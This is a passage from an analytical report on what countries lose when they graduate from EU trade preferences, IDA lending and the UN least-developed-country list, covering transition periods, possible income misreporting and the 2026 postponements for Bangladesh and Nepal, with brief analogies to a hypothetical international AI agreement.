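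Pradhan's *Impact of Losing Preferential Status* examines the EU's reform of its GSP at the start of 2014, when 52 countries and territories lost their preferences and 82 kept them. It covers almost 20,000 types of product from 2010 to 2017. It compares goods that had qualified for lower tariffs with other goods from the same country, so a general slump in its exports would not distort the result. It also allows for changes in European demand for each product.

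Exports to the EU fell after the preferences ended, with greater losses for manufactured goods and for countries that exported more than the median. These are observed losses, and they come from countries that the EU had mostly judged able to manage without help or that had other access to its market.

The averages may still understate what a heavy user of preferences would lose. Pradhan counted every eligible product from a country that left the scheme, whether or not exporters had been claiming the lower tariff on it. Exporters in countries that left because of a trade agreement with the EU may not have faced a higher tariff.

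The main figure for the LDCs is a projection by WTO economists that twelve countries preparing to leave the list could lose more than $6 billion of exports, or about 6 per cent of the total, mostly in clothing. The projection assumes how strongly buyers will react to higher prices, so it can estimate the size of the loss under that assumption but can't confirm that graduation reduces exports.

A country is likely to lose less from graduation if its exporters do not fully use its trade preferences. To claim a lower tariff, an exporter has to prove that enough of the work took place in the beneficiary country, and some fail the test or find the paperwork too expensive. Suppose a country sells $100 million of clothing to a market with an ordinary tariff of 12 per cent, and only $70 million of it enters duty-free. Graduation would add $8.4 million in duty, because the other $30 million is already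 taxed at the full rate. A projection that assumed full use of the preference would put the increase at $12 million, which is more than 40 per cent too high.

What an LDC loses in Europe also depends on whether it qualifies for GSP+ when it graduates. If it does, most of its goods still enter duty-free. Under the standard GSP, a large clothing exporter might exceed the new product limit and have to pay the ordinary tariff.

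### Which countries lose most

Aid losses are heaviest where aid is large relative to the economy. If aid fell by 59 per cent, a country that received 9 per cent of its GNI in aid would lose more than 5 per cent of its income, while one that received 1 per cent would lose about 0.6 per cent. A country is in more danger if its main donors follow IDA's threshold closely and have no strategic reason to keep giving, or if its government replaces the lost aid with expensive bonds.

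Trade losses fall mainly on countries that sell manufactured goods, especially clothing, to markets where ordinary tariffs are high. Bangladesh, which sends almost half its exports to the EU, is the clearest example.

The countries that have made the best use of trade preferences therefore stand to lose the most when those preferences end. With aid, the countries that used it best may lose the least, because a country that used it to build a tax system and attract investment should find it easier to replace. Income per person doesn't measure either kind of exposure. Tuvalu would keep its access to IDA's loans if it left the LDC list, while Bangladesh, whose income per person is less than half of Tuvalu's, could lose duty-free access to its largest market.

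## Do transition periods soften the loss?

The European Union lets a country keep its duty-free access for three years after it leaves the LDC list, so if Bangladesh leaves in November 2029, its clothing should enter without tariffs until late 2032. IDA and the UN also postpone or spread out what a graduating country loses. These arrangements clearly give countries more time, but hardly anyone has tested whether they leave countries better off than a sudden exit would.

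### IDA's staged terms

Lenders compare cheap loans by their grant element, the share of a loan that is in effect a gift because the repayments are worth less than the money lent. On the terms in force in April 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues put the grant element at 43 per cent for a regular IDA credit, 30 per cent for a credit on blend terms, and between 3.5 and 6 per cent for the IBRD loans available to recent graduates. On a loan of $100 million, a country gives up about $13 million when it moves from regular to blend terms, and another $24 million or more when it moves to the IBRD.

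The size of the loss also depends on when a country graduates. Blend credits usually carry a fixed rate, most recently 2.11 per cent, while IBRD rates move with the market, so a country loses more if it graduates when world interest rates are high. The gap between the two rates has grown considerably since 2022.

IDA softens the loss mainly by keeping countries in blend status for a long time before they graduate. Countries usually exit at the end of a replenishment, so a finance ministry doesn't lose its IDA money halfway through a three-year plan. The World Bank also set up an internal task force to advise governments on questions such as whether to use their IDA money early or late in the transition. That advice is of limited use to the many blend countries whose World Bank strategies don't mention graduation.

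### India's extra three years

India graduated in 2014, and IDA's members decided the usual steps were not enough. They agreed to give a new graduate exceptional support if its income was still below an older, higher IDA income line, it faced a sharp fall in World Bank lending, and it still had many poor people. India met all three conditions.

India would have received 11 per cent of the replenishment that ran from July 2014 to June 2017 if it had stayed in IDA. Members gave it two-thirds of that amount, for one replenishment only. The World Bank report that records the decision gives no dollar figure for India. Two-thirds of 11 per cent of the $52.1 billion replenishment would be $3.8 billion, but the Bank's country director for India put the support at $3.5 billion, according to NextBillion's *World Bank to offer transition support of $3.5 billion to India* (2014), so the 11 per cent probably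 did not apply to every part of the replenishment.

The loans saved India perhaps a quarter of a percentage point. Their interest rate was one point below that of an equivalent fixed-rate IBRD loan, but they also carried a service charge of 0.75 per cent. India needed the extra volume of lending more, because the IBRD limits how much it lends to any one country and India was too close to its limit to replace its IDA loans with IBRD ones. India agreed to buy special World Bank bonds so that it could borrow more, and its limit rose to $20.5 billion. The transitional support gave it three years of extra lending while these changes took effect.

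### Faster repayment of old loans

IDA also makes graduation harder by speeding up repayment. Since 1987 its credit agreements have included an accelerated repayment clause, which presumes that countries can repay faster as they develop. Under the 1996 version, the clause applies once a borrower's income has exceeded the operational cutoff for three consecutive years and the borrower is creditworthy for IBRD loans. IDA can then double the principal payments on a credit if a five-year grace period has passed. The borrower may instead pay interest, or a mixture of the two, as long as the change has the same present value to IDA.

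Suppose a country owes IDA $400 million and is repaying $20 million a year over 20 years. After acceleration, it pays $40 million a year for ten years. The total is the same, but the government has to find an extra $20 million a year just when it can no longer take out new IDA loans.

By November 2023 IDA had accelerated the credits of 18 countries, according to the World Bank, although it cancelled Sri Lanka's acceleration when that country returned to IDA in 2022. IDA has never used the clause against a country that had not yet graduated, even though a blend country that has been above the cutoff for three years would seem to meet both of its conditions. In practice, the clause makes graduating more expensive and gives blend countries one more reason not to graduate.

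India was one of nine graduates whose accelerated repayments helped fund the 2014 replenishment, so it was repaying old loans early while receiving transitional support. Accelerated repayments raised $2.3 billion for that replenishment, about two-thirds of the transitional support India received. The acceleration clause is hard on graduates, but it moves money to poorer borrowers.

### Time to prepare for leaving the LDC list

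The General Assembly normally gives a country three years between the decision to graduate it and its exit. It allowed Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal five years because of the pandemic, and the CDP has since recommended five for Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal. During this period the government is supposed to write a smooth transition strategy that lists the benefits the country may lose and sets out a response to each. The government is also supposed to change national laws to meet obligations from which LDCs are exempt.

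After a country graduates, many providers withdraw their support gradually or after a delay, and the CDP continues to monitor it. The committee can warn that a graduate is in trouble, but it can't make an importer or donor restore a benefit. The United Nations' *Implementation, effectiveness and added value of smooth transition measures and graduation support* (2024) calls for an updated General Assembly resolution with clearer guidance on what support graduates should get.

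Trade benefits have the most definite extensions. Britain and the EU both let countries keep LDC tariff rates for three years after they graduate. In October 2023, WTO members agreed to encourage, but not oblige, all importers with LDC preferences to withdraw them gradually. In early 2024, they decided that countries would keep the gentler dispute procedures and technical training that the WTO offers LDCs for three years after graduation. They did not extend the LDCs' exemption from patents on medicines, an exemption that matters to Bangladesh's drug makers.

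The European and British extensions delay the loss of preferences without reducing it. A graduate's clothing exports enter duty-free for three years, after which the EU tariff can rise to as much as 12 per cent in one step, unless the country has qualified for GSP+. Neither scheme raises the tariff gradually, for example by three points a year, which would make it easier for exporters and their customers to adjust.

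### One fall or several steps

Suppose a country loses $300 million a year in aid. Its government can replace the money with taxes, but it can increase tax revenue by only $100 million each year. The table compares a sudden stop in aid with a fall in three equal steps, in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tax revenue | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
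| Aid after a sudden stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall after a sudden stop | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Aid with three steps | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Shortfall with three steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country permanently loses $300 million a year in both cases. With the steps, donors cover the full $300 million of a temporary shortfall that the government would otherwise have to meet by borrowing or cutting spending.

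Two years' notice could achieve the same result without costing donors anything. If the government began raising taxes two years before the exit, it would have the full $300 million by the first year without aid. But ministers may not want to tax voters before they have to, especially if they expect a postponement. And if the government raises no taxes at all, the three steps only delay the full $300 million shortfall until year three. The bond sales that Ahuja and Cheng found after aid cuts are a reason to doubt that governments would use the time to raise taxes, as the example assumes.

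### Does phasing work?

Nobody appears to have measured whether countries do better because IDA's terms harden in stages, whether the extra lending to India made a difference, or whether the EU's three-year transition period helps exporters adjust. Nor does anyone appear to have measured the effects of smooth transition strategies or monitoring after exit. A good test would compare similar countries that graduated with and without such help, which is difficult because almost every graduate has had some.

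The United Nations points out that all seven countries that had left the LDC list by the 2024 review still met the criteria for leaving, and takes this as a sign that graduation lasts. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether the transition measures helped. The CDP chose these countries because it expected their progress to last, and most are small states with unusual sources of income such as tourism, oil or diamonds. The criteria also don't measure the exports or aid that a country lost.

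There is also no good evidence on how long a transition should be. Bangladesh had five years to prepare and then obtained three more. Five years may have been too short, or a government with valuable benefits to lose may ask for an extension however long the transition is.

IDA's phased exit also doesn't bind other donors, whose cuts usually account for most of the aid a country loses. The OECD's *Strengthened Process for Graduation from the DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2025) proposes a way to make leaving the donors' common list of aid recipients more sustainable, but the donors decided at the outset not to reconsider the income test itself.

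### What certainty was worth to exporters

The closest evidence concerns the threat of losing a preference. The EU's product limits also applied to GSP+ countries until 2014. *Go ahead and trade* (Borchert and Di Ubaldo, 2020) tested whether those countries' exports rose once the limits no longer applied to them.

Borchert and Di Ubaldo used product-level data on EU imports from 2009 to 2016 to compare products that qualified for GSP+ with non-qualifying products from the same countries, and with exports from countries in the standard GSP. After the reform, EU imports of the qualifying products were about 45 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, allowing for changes in tariffs. Some countries, notably Pakistan, joined GSP+ at about the same time and so also faced lower tariffs. But imports rose by about 35 per cent even for products whose tariffs had not changed, which Borchert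 and Di Ubaldo attribute to greater certainty.

They also checked whether GSP+ countries had gained simply because many competitors had been removed from the GSP. The results changed little when they kept only the product groups in which the remaining countries had already supplied at least three-quarters of GSP imports.

If exporters had been holding back for fear of the limit, imports should have risen most in the product groups near it. They rose by 71 per cent in those groups and by 45 per cent in the others, but the groups near the limit contained few products, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance. The 45 per cent rise is also hard to explain, because exporters far from the limit had little reason to fear it.

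Two further results are reasons for caution. To compare exports to the EU with exports elsewhere, Borchert and Di Ubaldo had to use broader product categories, some of which mixed qualifying and non-qualifying goods. When they counted a category only if everything in it qualified, the rise in EU imports shrank to about 15 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. With a looser definition, the rise was about 40 per cent, but exports of the same goods to the rest of the world also rose, by about 12 per cent. Borchert and Di Ubaldo interpret this as a beneficial spillover, but these goods could also have been selling better everywhere for some other reason. Based on this study, certainty probably helped, though perhaps by less than the headline figure.

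Their later paper, *The Trade Impact of Surprise Graduations from the EU's GSP scheme* (2024), studies countries that did lose preferences, without warning. It estimates that exports of the affected products to the EU fell by nearly 35 per cent on average after three years. The fall ranged from 24 per cent for India to 67 per cent for Nigeria. Exports of closely related products that had never qualified for the GSP nearly doubled, as producers switched to goods whose tariffs had not changed.

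*The impact of GSP Graduations on Indian Exporters* (2025), also by Borchert and Di Ubaldo, follows individual firms. Some stopped exporting. Those that continued sold less abroad, cut their prices, bought fewer materials and moved resources into unaffected products. A firm with several years' notice could start that move before the tariff rose, which is the best argument for a transition period. Both studies measure the harm from a sudden loss, but neither compares surprise graduations with expected ones, so they don't show how much of that harm notice would prevent.

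Together, the trade studies suggest that a transition should have an end date that firms can trust. A three-year extension that everyone expects to end on time may encourage more investment than a longer one that governments renegotiate every year.

This kind of certainty would be harder to provide in an AI agreement. Companies might hesitate to build data centres in a state freed from a cap on training if inspectors could reimpose the cap at every review. The EU could remove its product limit with little risk to safety, but states could not safely promise never to restore a training cap. They could raise the cap in stages and check safeguards at each stage. The stages would protect other states from a mistaken promotion, though the state moving up would probably want fewer of them.

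### Who pays for a softer exit

In July 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues proposed a new kind of IBRD loan with terms between blend terms and ordinary IBRD terms. Their example has a fixed interest rate of 3 per cent and repayment over 20 years, with no principal due for the first five. Its grant element would be 19 per cent, which would split the drop from 30 per cent to about 5 into two roughly equal steps. The IBRD could reserve these loans for fields such as education and health, where borrowing tends to fall after graduation, and use its ordinary terms for projects that earn money sooner.

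Under their scenario, the IBRD would lend about $10 billion more a year, $7 billion to $8 billion of it on the new terms. They estimate the cost at $1 billion to $1.1 billion a year and would pay for it from the IBRD's net income, which was $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025. They believe the IBRD could carry the loans without losing its top credit rating, because its own capital rules leave room for about $100 billion more lending. They concede that riskier borrowers could use up that room faster than expected.

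Smoothing one country's exit can leave less money for poorer countries when both draw on the same fund. After India left IDA, its transitional support took about 7 per cent of a replenishment, and IDA cited that support as one reason for borrowing from donors as well as taking their grants. Each extra year that a blend country spends in IDA also uses money that could go to poorer countries.

Using IBRD profits would shift this burden without removing it, because the IBRD also gives part of its profits to IDA. In fiscal 2025 it gave just over a third, or about $0.8 billion. If it had also paid for the new loans that year, it would have had only about half a billion dollars left for its reserves and everything else. The poorest countries would gain from the IDA money this freed up, but in a year of low profits the IBRD might have to choose between helping graduates and giving to IDA.

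Trade preferences don't draw on a common fund, so extending them hurts different parties. The EU gives up tariff revenue during a graduate's three extra years, and European clothing makers face cheaper competition. Countries still on the LDC list also face cheaper competition, because they have to compete with Bangladesh on equal terms for three more years.

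## Do countries understate income or hold back to stay eligible?

A country can lose a great deal of aid when it crosses a threshold, so a government close to one has a reason to stay below it. It can ask openly for more time, as Bangladesh did. It might also quietly understate the country's income, slow its real progress, or avoid requesting the assessment that would lead to graduation. Researchers have looked most closely for misreported income, and have found signs of it only in countries that depend heavily on aid.

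### The incentive to stay below the line

Suppose a country of ten million people has a true income of $1,370 per person, $5 above IDA's cutoff. Its GNI is $13.7 billion, and it receives aid worth 9 per cent of that, or about $1.2 billion a year. Estimates of how much aid falls after a country crosses the cutoff range from about 20 to 59 per cent, so this country could eventually lose between $250 million and $730 million a year.

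If the government reported $1,360 instead, the country would stay under the cutoff. Its statisticians would need to lower GNI by only $100 million, or 0.7 per cent, a small change given the large errors in many poor countries' national accounts. Reporting the true figure might bring some prestige and a little more interest from investors, but it would not change the country's real income.

In practice the incentive is weaker, because the loss comes late. According to the 2013 draft by Knack and colleagues, the World Bank's projections assumed five years between a country crossing the income threshold and the end of new IDA lending, but the real interval varied widely. A finance minister may be out of office by then. The government may also not realise how many other donors follow IDA. If it expected only IDA to cut aid, it would expect to lose about $100 million a year.

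Economists test for this behaviour by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of countries just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. A sudden loss of aid at the threshold should cause bunching, because a country at $1,370 can keep a lot of aid with a small adjustment, while a country at $1,900 would need a much larger one.

A loss that grew gradually with income should not cause bunching. If aid fell by the same $250 million, but evenly as income rose from $1,100 to $1,600, each extra dollar of reported income per person would cost the country $500,000. Reporting $10 less would save $5 million instead of $250 million, and no particular income would be worth aiming for. Governments might still understate income slightly, but a test for bunching would not detect it.

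Countries leave IDA gradually, but a few dollars' difference in income can still decide when the process starts. Knack and colleagues argued in 2014 for an even more gradual exit, mainly to soften the drop in aid.

### Signs of misreported income

Two studies found no bunching at IDA's income cutoff. For their 2013 draft, Knack and colleagues used 1,895 annual income figures from the 95 countries that were eligible for IDA at any time between 1987 and 2010. They found no statistically significant jump at the cutoff in how closely the figures clustered.

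The draft reports a small fall in the density of countries from just below the line to just above it, and calls this the opposite of what bunching would produce. But bunching below the line would produce a fall, so either the sign or the interpretation is wrong. Either way, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Galiani and colleagues grouped income figures from the same period into $100 bands and also found no significant excess below the line. They give three reasons to doubt that manipulation is common:

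- World Bank staff often adjust a government's national accounts, and the government can't fully predict the adjustments, the exchange rate or the population estimate the Bank will use.
- The cutoff moves each year with world inflation, so the government doesn't know exactly what figure it has to stay below.
- A country that crosses the line can remain eligible if the Bank judges its credit too weak.

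These are good reasons to think a government would struggle to hit a precise target. It could still lean towards low estimates whenever it is near the eligibility threshold.

Both studies used the World Development Indicators, a database that the World Bank keeps revising. The figures a researcher downloads for 1995 may therefore differ from those officials had when deciding which countries were poor enough for IDA. To address this, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, ran separate tests on the current database and on figures from back issues of the printed *World Bank Atlas*, which had gone through far fewer revisions.

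In the *Atlas* figures, Kerner and colleagues found patterns around the IDA cutoff that were consistent with governments managing their data to keep aid. The patterns appeared only among aid-dependent countries. They held up under a variety of statistical models but were somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. The researchers found no such evidence in the current database and concluded that revisions had removed most, perhaps all, of any bias.

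The three studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. None of them found a pattern in the revised data. The two earlier ones also pooled aid-dependent countries with others, which would make a pattern confined to aid-dependent countries harder to detect.

Aid decisions depend on the early income figures. If a country's first published income is $1,350 and the Bank later revises it to $1,390, IDA may already have lent the country money for another year as though it were below the cutoff.

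Possible misreporting does little to weaken the finding that losing aid slows growth. If a government understated income before crossing the income threshold and corrected it afterwards, reported growth would be too high just as aid fell. Galiani and colleagues point out that this would make aid look less useful than it was.

### What the pattern says about intent

The finding fits the incentive, because the pattern appears only where countries have a lot at stake. Ordinary mistakes are a less likely explanation, because they would not normally cluster around a cutoff that the World Bank chose for its own budgetary reasons.

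But the pattern cannot show who lowered the figures, or whether anyone did so dishonestly. A national statistical office might falsify a number, or choose the lower of two defensible estimates of farm output. World Bank staff might also make a cautious adjustment that happens to leave the country below the threshold.

A government could also delay a statistical revision that it expected to raise measured income. The figures it published in the meantime would correctly follow the existing method, but the delay would keep the country eligible. Ghana, by contrast, published a revision around 2010 that helped move it above the income threshold.

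The pattern also cannot show that a particular country cheated, since some countries will fall just below any cutoff by coincidence. The result's sensitivity to individual countries is a more serious weakness. If dropping one or two countries weakens the result, a few cases may account for much of it, and misreporting may be rare even among countries that depend on aid. The evidence justifies checking early figures carefully, but it does not show that aid-dependent governments generally understate their income.

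Inspectors under an AI agreement could run the same kind of test. If a higher capability score brought heavier duties, they should look for states just below the threshold. If a higher safeguards score lifted a cap on training, they should look just above the pass mark. In both cases, they would need to keep the scores states first submitted, because later corrections could erase the pattern.

### Slowing real progress

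Deliberately slowing the economy would be a very expensive way to stay eligible. If the country in the example gave up one year of 3 per cent growth, its GNI would be about $410 million lower, and it would remain a year behind from then on. In return, it would keep at most $730 million of aid for one extra year. The lost income would exceed the aid by the end of the second year.

The government would bear only part of that loss. If it collected 15 per cent of GNI in taxes, its revenue would fall by about $60 million in the first year. If all the aid went through its budget, the government could be better off for roughly four to ten years even though the country was poorer. But voters tend to notice slow growth, and no finance ministry can control growth precisely enough to keep income just below the threshold.

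There is little direct evidence on whether any government has delayed reforms to stay eligible. If governments had been saving reforms until they crossed the eligibility threshold, the quality of their policies should have improved afterwards. The data of Galiani and colleagues show no such improvement, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because a government might never carry out the reforms it had put off.

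Exporters may be more likely than governments to hold back, because a limit on a single product gives them a specific level of sales to stay below. European imports from GSP+ countries rose after the product limits stopped applying to those countries, which fits this explanation, but imports of products nowhere near the limit rose too. A single firm also has little reason to hold back unless it dominates its country's exports, because its domestic competitors could use up whatever room it left.

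### Not asking for an assessment

A gap country can stay in IDA by never requesting the creditworthiness assessment that could make it a blend country. Its government does not have to falsify data or harm the economy to do so.

Many gap countries have been above the income cutoff for years. Their governments may be avoiding the assessment, or they may not apply because they expect to fail. Bolivia stayed in IDA for many years after crossing the income line because its credit was too weak, so requesting an assessment would probably have changed nothing.

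Outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart. The Bank's creditworthiness assessments are so confidential that most of its staff can't see them, according to Galiani and colleagues. If a gap country has no positive assessment, the public doesn't know whether it applied and failed or never applied. The Bank could settle the question by assessing every gap country on a fixed schedule and publishing the dates, even if it kept the details secret.

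Guyana is the clearest case where weak finances seem unlikely to explain the delay, because it became a high-income country before the Bank had assessed it. Even there, the missing assessment shows that the rule allows delay but doesn't show that the government intended it.

### Trade preferences and protection at home

Trade preferences may also encourage governments to hold back by keeping their own tariffs high. In an ordinary trade negotiation, a government cuts its tariffs in return for cuts abroad, so its exporters have a reason to campaign for lower tariffs at home, against the industries that want protection. The GSP involves no such exchange, so exporters have less reason to campaign. Opening the economy might also raise exports and bring the country closer to losing its preferences.

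Ozden and Reinhardt (2005), in *The perversity of preferences*, examined whether trade preferences affected countries' own trade policies. They built a simple model of how a small country chooses its trade policy and tested it on data for 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000. Countries removed from the GSP adopted more liberal trade policies than those that stayed eligible. The authors also corrected for the possibility that a country's trade policy affected its chances of removal.

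That correction matters because the United States did not choose at random which countries to remove. The four Asian economies it removed in 1989 were already highly successful exporters, and might have opened further even if they had kept their preferences. And if the United States removed a country over its trade barriers and kept pressing it to cut tariffs, that pressure, rather than the loss of preferences, could have caused the cuts. A statistical correction can reduce these problems, but it depends on assumptions about what else affects trade policy.

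The threat of removal from the GSP may also push a government to open its market to satisfy the United States, so the program could lead some countries to adopt more liberal trade policies while they are in it. The overall effect depends on whether this pressure outweighs the loss of exporters' support for lower tariffs.

Even if Ozden and Reinhardt are right about the effect, governments may have kept tariffs high because fewer exporters were asking for cuts, rather than to stay eligible. In that case, losing eligibility would change the politics of trade at home even though no government had planned to hold back.

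Later research has not settled the matter. Ornelas (2016) reviewed the evidence on favourable trade rules for poorer countries in *Special and Differential Treatment for Developing Countries*. He gave the short answer "hard to say" on whether one-way preferences lead recipient countries to adopt more liberal trade policies.

His own figures give the bargaining argument some indirect support. WTO members promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings. Developing countries that joined from 1993 onwards, when existing members demanded more of newcomers, generally accepted lower ceilings than older members. China, which joined in 2001, had an average ceiling of 10 per cent in 2013, compared with almost 50 per cent for India, a founding member of GATT. The difference was smaller for the tariffs countries actually charged. This suggests that governments open their markets further when they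 have to give something in return, but it doesn't show that losing GSP preferences has the same effect.

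## How have states delayed graduation, and what happens when a graduate falls back?

A government that wants to keep its benefits can ask for more time rather than understate its income or avoid an assessment. Since 2005 the UN General Assembly has postponed seven countries' departure from the LDC list, each time by three years.

### Bangladesh's three extra years

Bangladesh met the criteria for leaving the least-developed-country list in 2018 and again in 2021. It would ordinarily have left in 2024, but the General Assembly allowed two extra years because of the pandemic and set the date at 24 November 2026. In 2025 business groups lobbied for a longer delay. The interim government formed after the July 2024 uprising at first favoured a postponement but later decided against it, according to the Centre for Policy Dialogue (2026), a think tank in Dhaka.

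An elected government took office in Bangladesh on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day to delay graduation by three years. The CDP considered the request under a procedure for countries in crisis. Bangladesh was well above all three thresholds and in very little danger of falling back, but the committee concluded that an extension would be appropriate if the country made significant progress on domestic reforms, according to the UN's *Bangladesh graduation status*.

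The committee had doubts about the length of the requested extension. *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (The Financial Express, 2026) quotes it as writing that "a shorter extension of the preparatory period would appear more conducive" to a lasting graduation. Bangladesh's finance ministry presented the assessment as support for its request, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported that the committee had recommended three years, but the committee's wording supports neither account.

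On 21 July the Economic and Social Council took note of the CDP's conclusions and asked the General Assembly to act before 24 November. The deadline mattered because, as Huda pointed out in *BD LDC graduation now faces UNGA test* (2026), Bangladesh would have left the list on schedule if the Assembly had not acted.

The Assembly voted on 29 October to move Bangladesh's graduation to 24 November 2029. *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that Uruguay introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and that nobody spoke against it. Bangladesh's foreign minister was presiding over the Assembly, but with no opposition this probably made little difference. The European Union, France and Canada supported the extension and urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. The EU did so even though it had the most to lose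 from the delay, because it gives up tariff revenue on almost half of Bangladesh's exports.

### The arguments over the delay

Bangladesh's government based its request on nine shocks. The CDP had already considered four of them in 2024, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and had decided then that they did not justify an extension. According to LightCastle Partners, the other five had appeared or worsened since:

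- conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea
- the failure of a WTO conference in March 2026 to extend several exemptions for LDCs
- newly discovered irregularities in Bangladesh's banks
- the change of government after the 2024 uprising
- a shortage of money for the 1.09 million Rohingya refugees in the country

The Middle East conflict became much more serious for Bangladesh when war broke out in Iran on 28 February, because Qatar supplies 78 per cent of the country's imported liquefied natural gas. The war strengthened the case for delaying graduation, but it can't have prompted the government's request, which was sent ten days before the war began.

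The economy was weak. Growth fell from 5.8 per cent in the 2023 fiscal year to 3.7 per cent in 2025. By March 2026 borrowers had stopped repaying nearly a third of all bank loans, and the government had taken over five insolvent banks at a cost of 0.5 per cent of GDP. Taxes brought in only 6.8 per cent of GDP, so the government had little money to help exporters adjust. According to The Daily Star's *LDC graduation*, a UN expert panel also warned of weak public finances and the loss of trade preferences. The Atlantic Council saw the request as an honest admission of how much the country stood to lose.

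Many of these problems long predate the shocks. The tax authority has missed its original revenue target for 14 years in a row. Three more years of duty-free exports won't make borrowers repay their loans or more people pay tax. The CDP wrote that it was unclear how an extension would help without significant progress on reform, according to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*.

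The committee also worried that a longer stay would postpone the benefits of leaving, because exporters who keep their preferences have less reason to move into goods that can sell without them. Meanwhile, their competitors are securing better access to the EU market. India concluded a trade agreement with the EU in January 2026, and Vietnam's exports will enter tariff-free from January 2027.

Debapriya Bhattacharya, a Bangladeshi economist who sits on the CDP, called the extension an exceptional opportunity. After the vote, he warned that failing to reform would break the country's word and damage its credibility, bdnews24.com's Bengali edition reported. He thought the promise was now a political one that the government could not leave to officials, because the prime minister had written personally to the UN secretary-general.

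That promise has little legal force. LightCastle Partners point out that Bangladesh faces no formal penalty for failing to carry out the reforms and will graduate in 2029 whether or not it completes them. A government that neglected its banks might find it easier to argue for another delay, because its economy would be weaker. The CDP has said it will not support a further extension, but the General Assembly has already given Bangladesh more time than the committee thought best, so exporters can't treat the new date as certain.

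Bangladesh had a reasonable case for some delay, because the energy shock was serious and the country could not have prevented it. The case for three years is much weaker. The CDP noted that all five earlier extensions also lasted three years, which suggests that the length was chosen more from habit than from any estimate of what Bangladesh needed.

### Nepal asked and Laos left

Nepal and Laos were due to leave least-developed-country status on the same date as Bangladesh. The General Assembly approved all three graduations on 24 November 2021 (UN, 2021).

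In mid-May 2026, Nepal asked to delay its graduation by three years. Its foreign ministry cited geopolitical tensions, a weak recovery, delays in carrying out its plans, and risks to jobs and exports, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal moves to defer LDC graduation until 2029* (2026). A few days earlier, an official had said the country needed at least two to two and a half years, according to the newspaper's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026). The CDP supported an extension if Nepal drew up a clear plan with deadlines for revising its transition strategy, according to the UN's *Nepal graduation status*. The Assembly granted the three years in the same resolution as Bangladesh's extension.

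Nepal had a better economic reason for caution than Bangladesh, because its income was still just below the threshold. But Nepal had already sought delays after the 2015 earthquake and during the pandemic. Analysts in Nepal regard the repeated postponements as a major cause of the country's poor preparation and weak economic structure, according to eKantipur's *Nepal asks for 3 more years to upgrade to developing country status* (2026). The weak economy could also have led governments to ask for delays.

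Laos became the ninth country to graduate, on schedule, on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO (2026). Its poverty rate had fallen from 46 per cent in 1993 to about 15 per cent, and its economy grew by an average of 5.6 per cent a year between 2015 and 2025, as Xinhua reported in *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). Yet Laos has a very low credit rating, and its trade depended on the same world economy that Bangladesh and Nepal gave as a reason to wait.

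Laos left the least-developed-country list when it did largely because its government wanted to. The country sells much more to its neighbours than to Europe, so it had less to lose than Bangladesh. A late request for delay would also have embarrassed its ministers, because the government had been promising graduation for a quarter of a century. Laos's departure left 43 countries on the list, 13 of which were at some stage of leaving.

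### Earlier delays

The General Assembly approved the graduation of the Maldives on 20 December 2004. Six days later a tsunami struck the islands, and the Assembly postponed the start of their transition by three years. Samoa received an extension after a tsunami in 2009, and Vanuatu after Cyclone Pam in 2015. In August 2023 the Assembly postponed Solomon Islands' graduation to 13 December 2027 because shocks had severely disrupted its preparations, according to the UN's *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category*.

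| Country | Grounds for delay | Length | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | Tsunami | 3 years | Left in 2011 |
| Samoa | Tsunami | 3 years | Left in 2014 |
| Vanuatu | Cyclone | 3 years | Left in 2020 |
| Angola | Fall in oil prices | 3 years | No longer meets the criteria |
| Solomon Islands | Disasters and unrest | 3 years | Due to leave in 2027 |
| Bangladesh | Economic and political shocks | 3 years | Due to leave in 2029 |
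| Nepal | Economic shocks, slow preparation | 3 years | Due to leave in 2029 |
| Kiribati | Permanent vulnerability | No limit | No date, 8 years after the CDP's recommendation |
| Tuvalu | Permanent vulnerability | No limit | No date, 14 years after the CDP's recommendation |

Angola instead appealed directly to the General Assembly in 2021, with Portugal's help, because its case had already been through the UN Committee for Development Policy and the Economic and Social Council. It argued that the fall in oil prices had damaged its whole economy. In 2024 the committee found that Angola no longer met the criteria for graduation, which supported that argument.

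The Economic and Social Council has not sent the cases of Kiribati and Tuvalu to the General Assembly, so neither country has ever had a graduation date or needed an extension. Both are low-lying Pacific states, and rising seas threaten their existence.

### Which grounds succeed

All of the grounds in the table have delayed graduation. A natural disaster is the easiest to defend because it happens on a known day, no government can stage one, and the damage to roads and hotels is visible. The disaster delays for the Maldives, Samoa and Vanuatu were also temporary, as each country graduated after a single extension.

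General economic trouble is harder to assess as grounds for delay, because every country has some and the government's own policies may have caused part of it. Bangladesh and Nepal succeeded on these grounds anyway. Governments are beginning to treat three extra years as normal. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that ministers and officials recognised in a recent statement that countries need at least five years to prepare and might need three more after a shock. Eight years of preparation would be longer than the six a country normally takes to qualify and leave.

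Arguments about permanent vulnerability have produced the longest delays, even though the CDP doesn't accept it as a reason to stay on the list. This is because, before the General Assembly sets a graduation date, a country stays on the list unless the Council acts, and a few sympathetic members can prevent that. Once there is a date, the country leaves unless the Assembly acts, so its government has to win support for a delay.

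An AI agreement would have to choose between the same two defaults, and the choice would matter more where graduation lifts restrictions. States already free of the limits would then be the ones requesting delay. They would lose nothing by asking, while the state that had passed its inspection would stay restricted. If the agreement granted every request, as the General Assembly has done in these seven cases, states in the upper tier could keep a rival out for years.

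### China's loans from the IBRD

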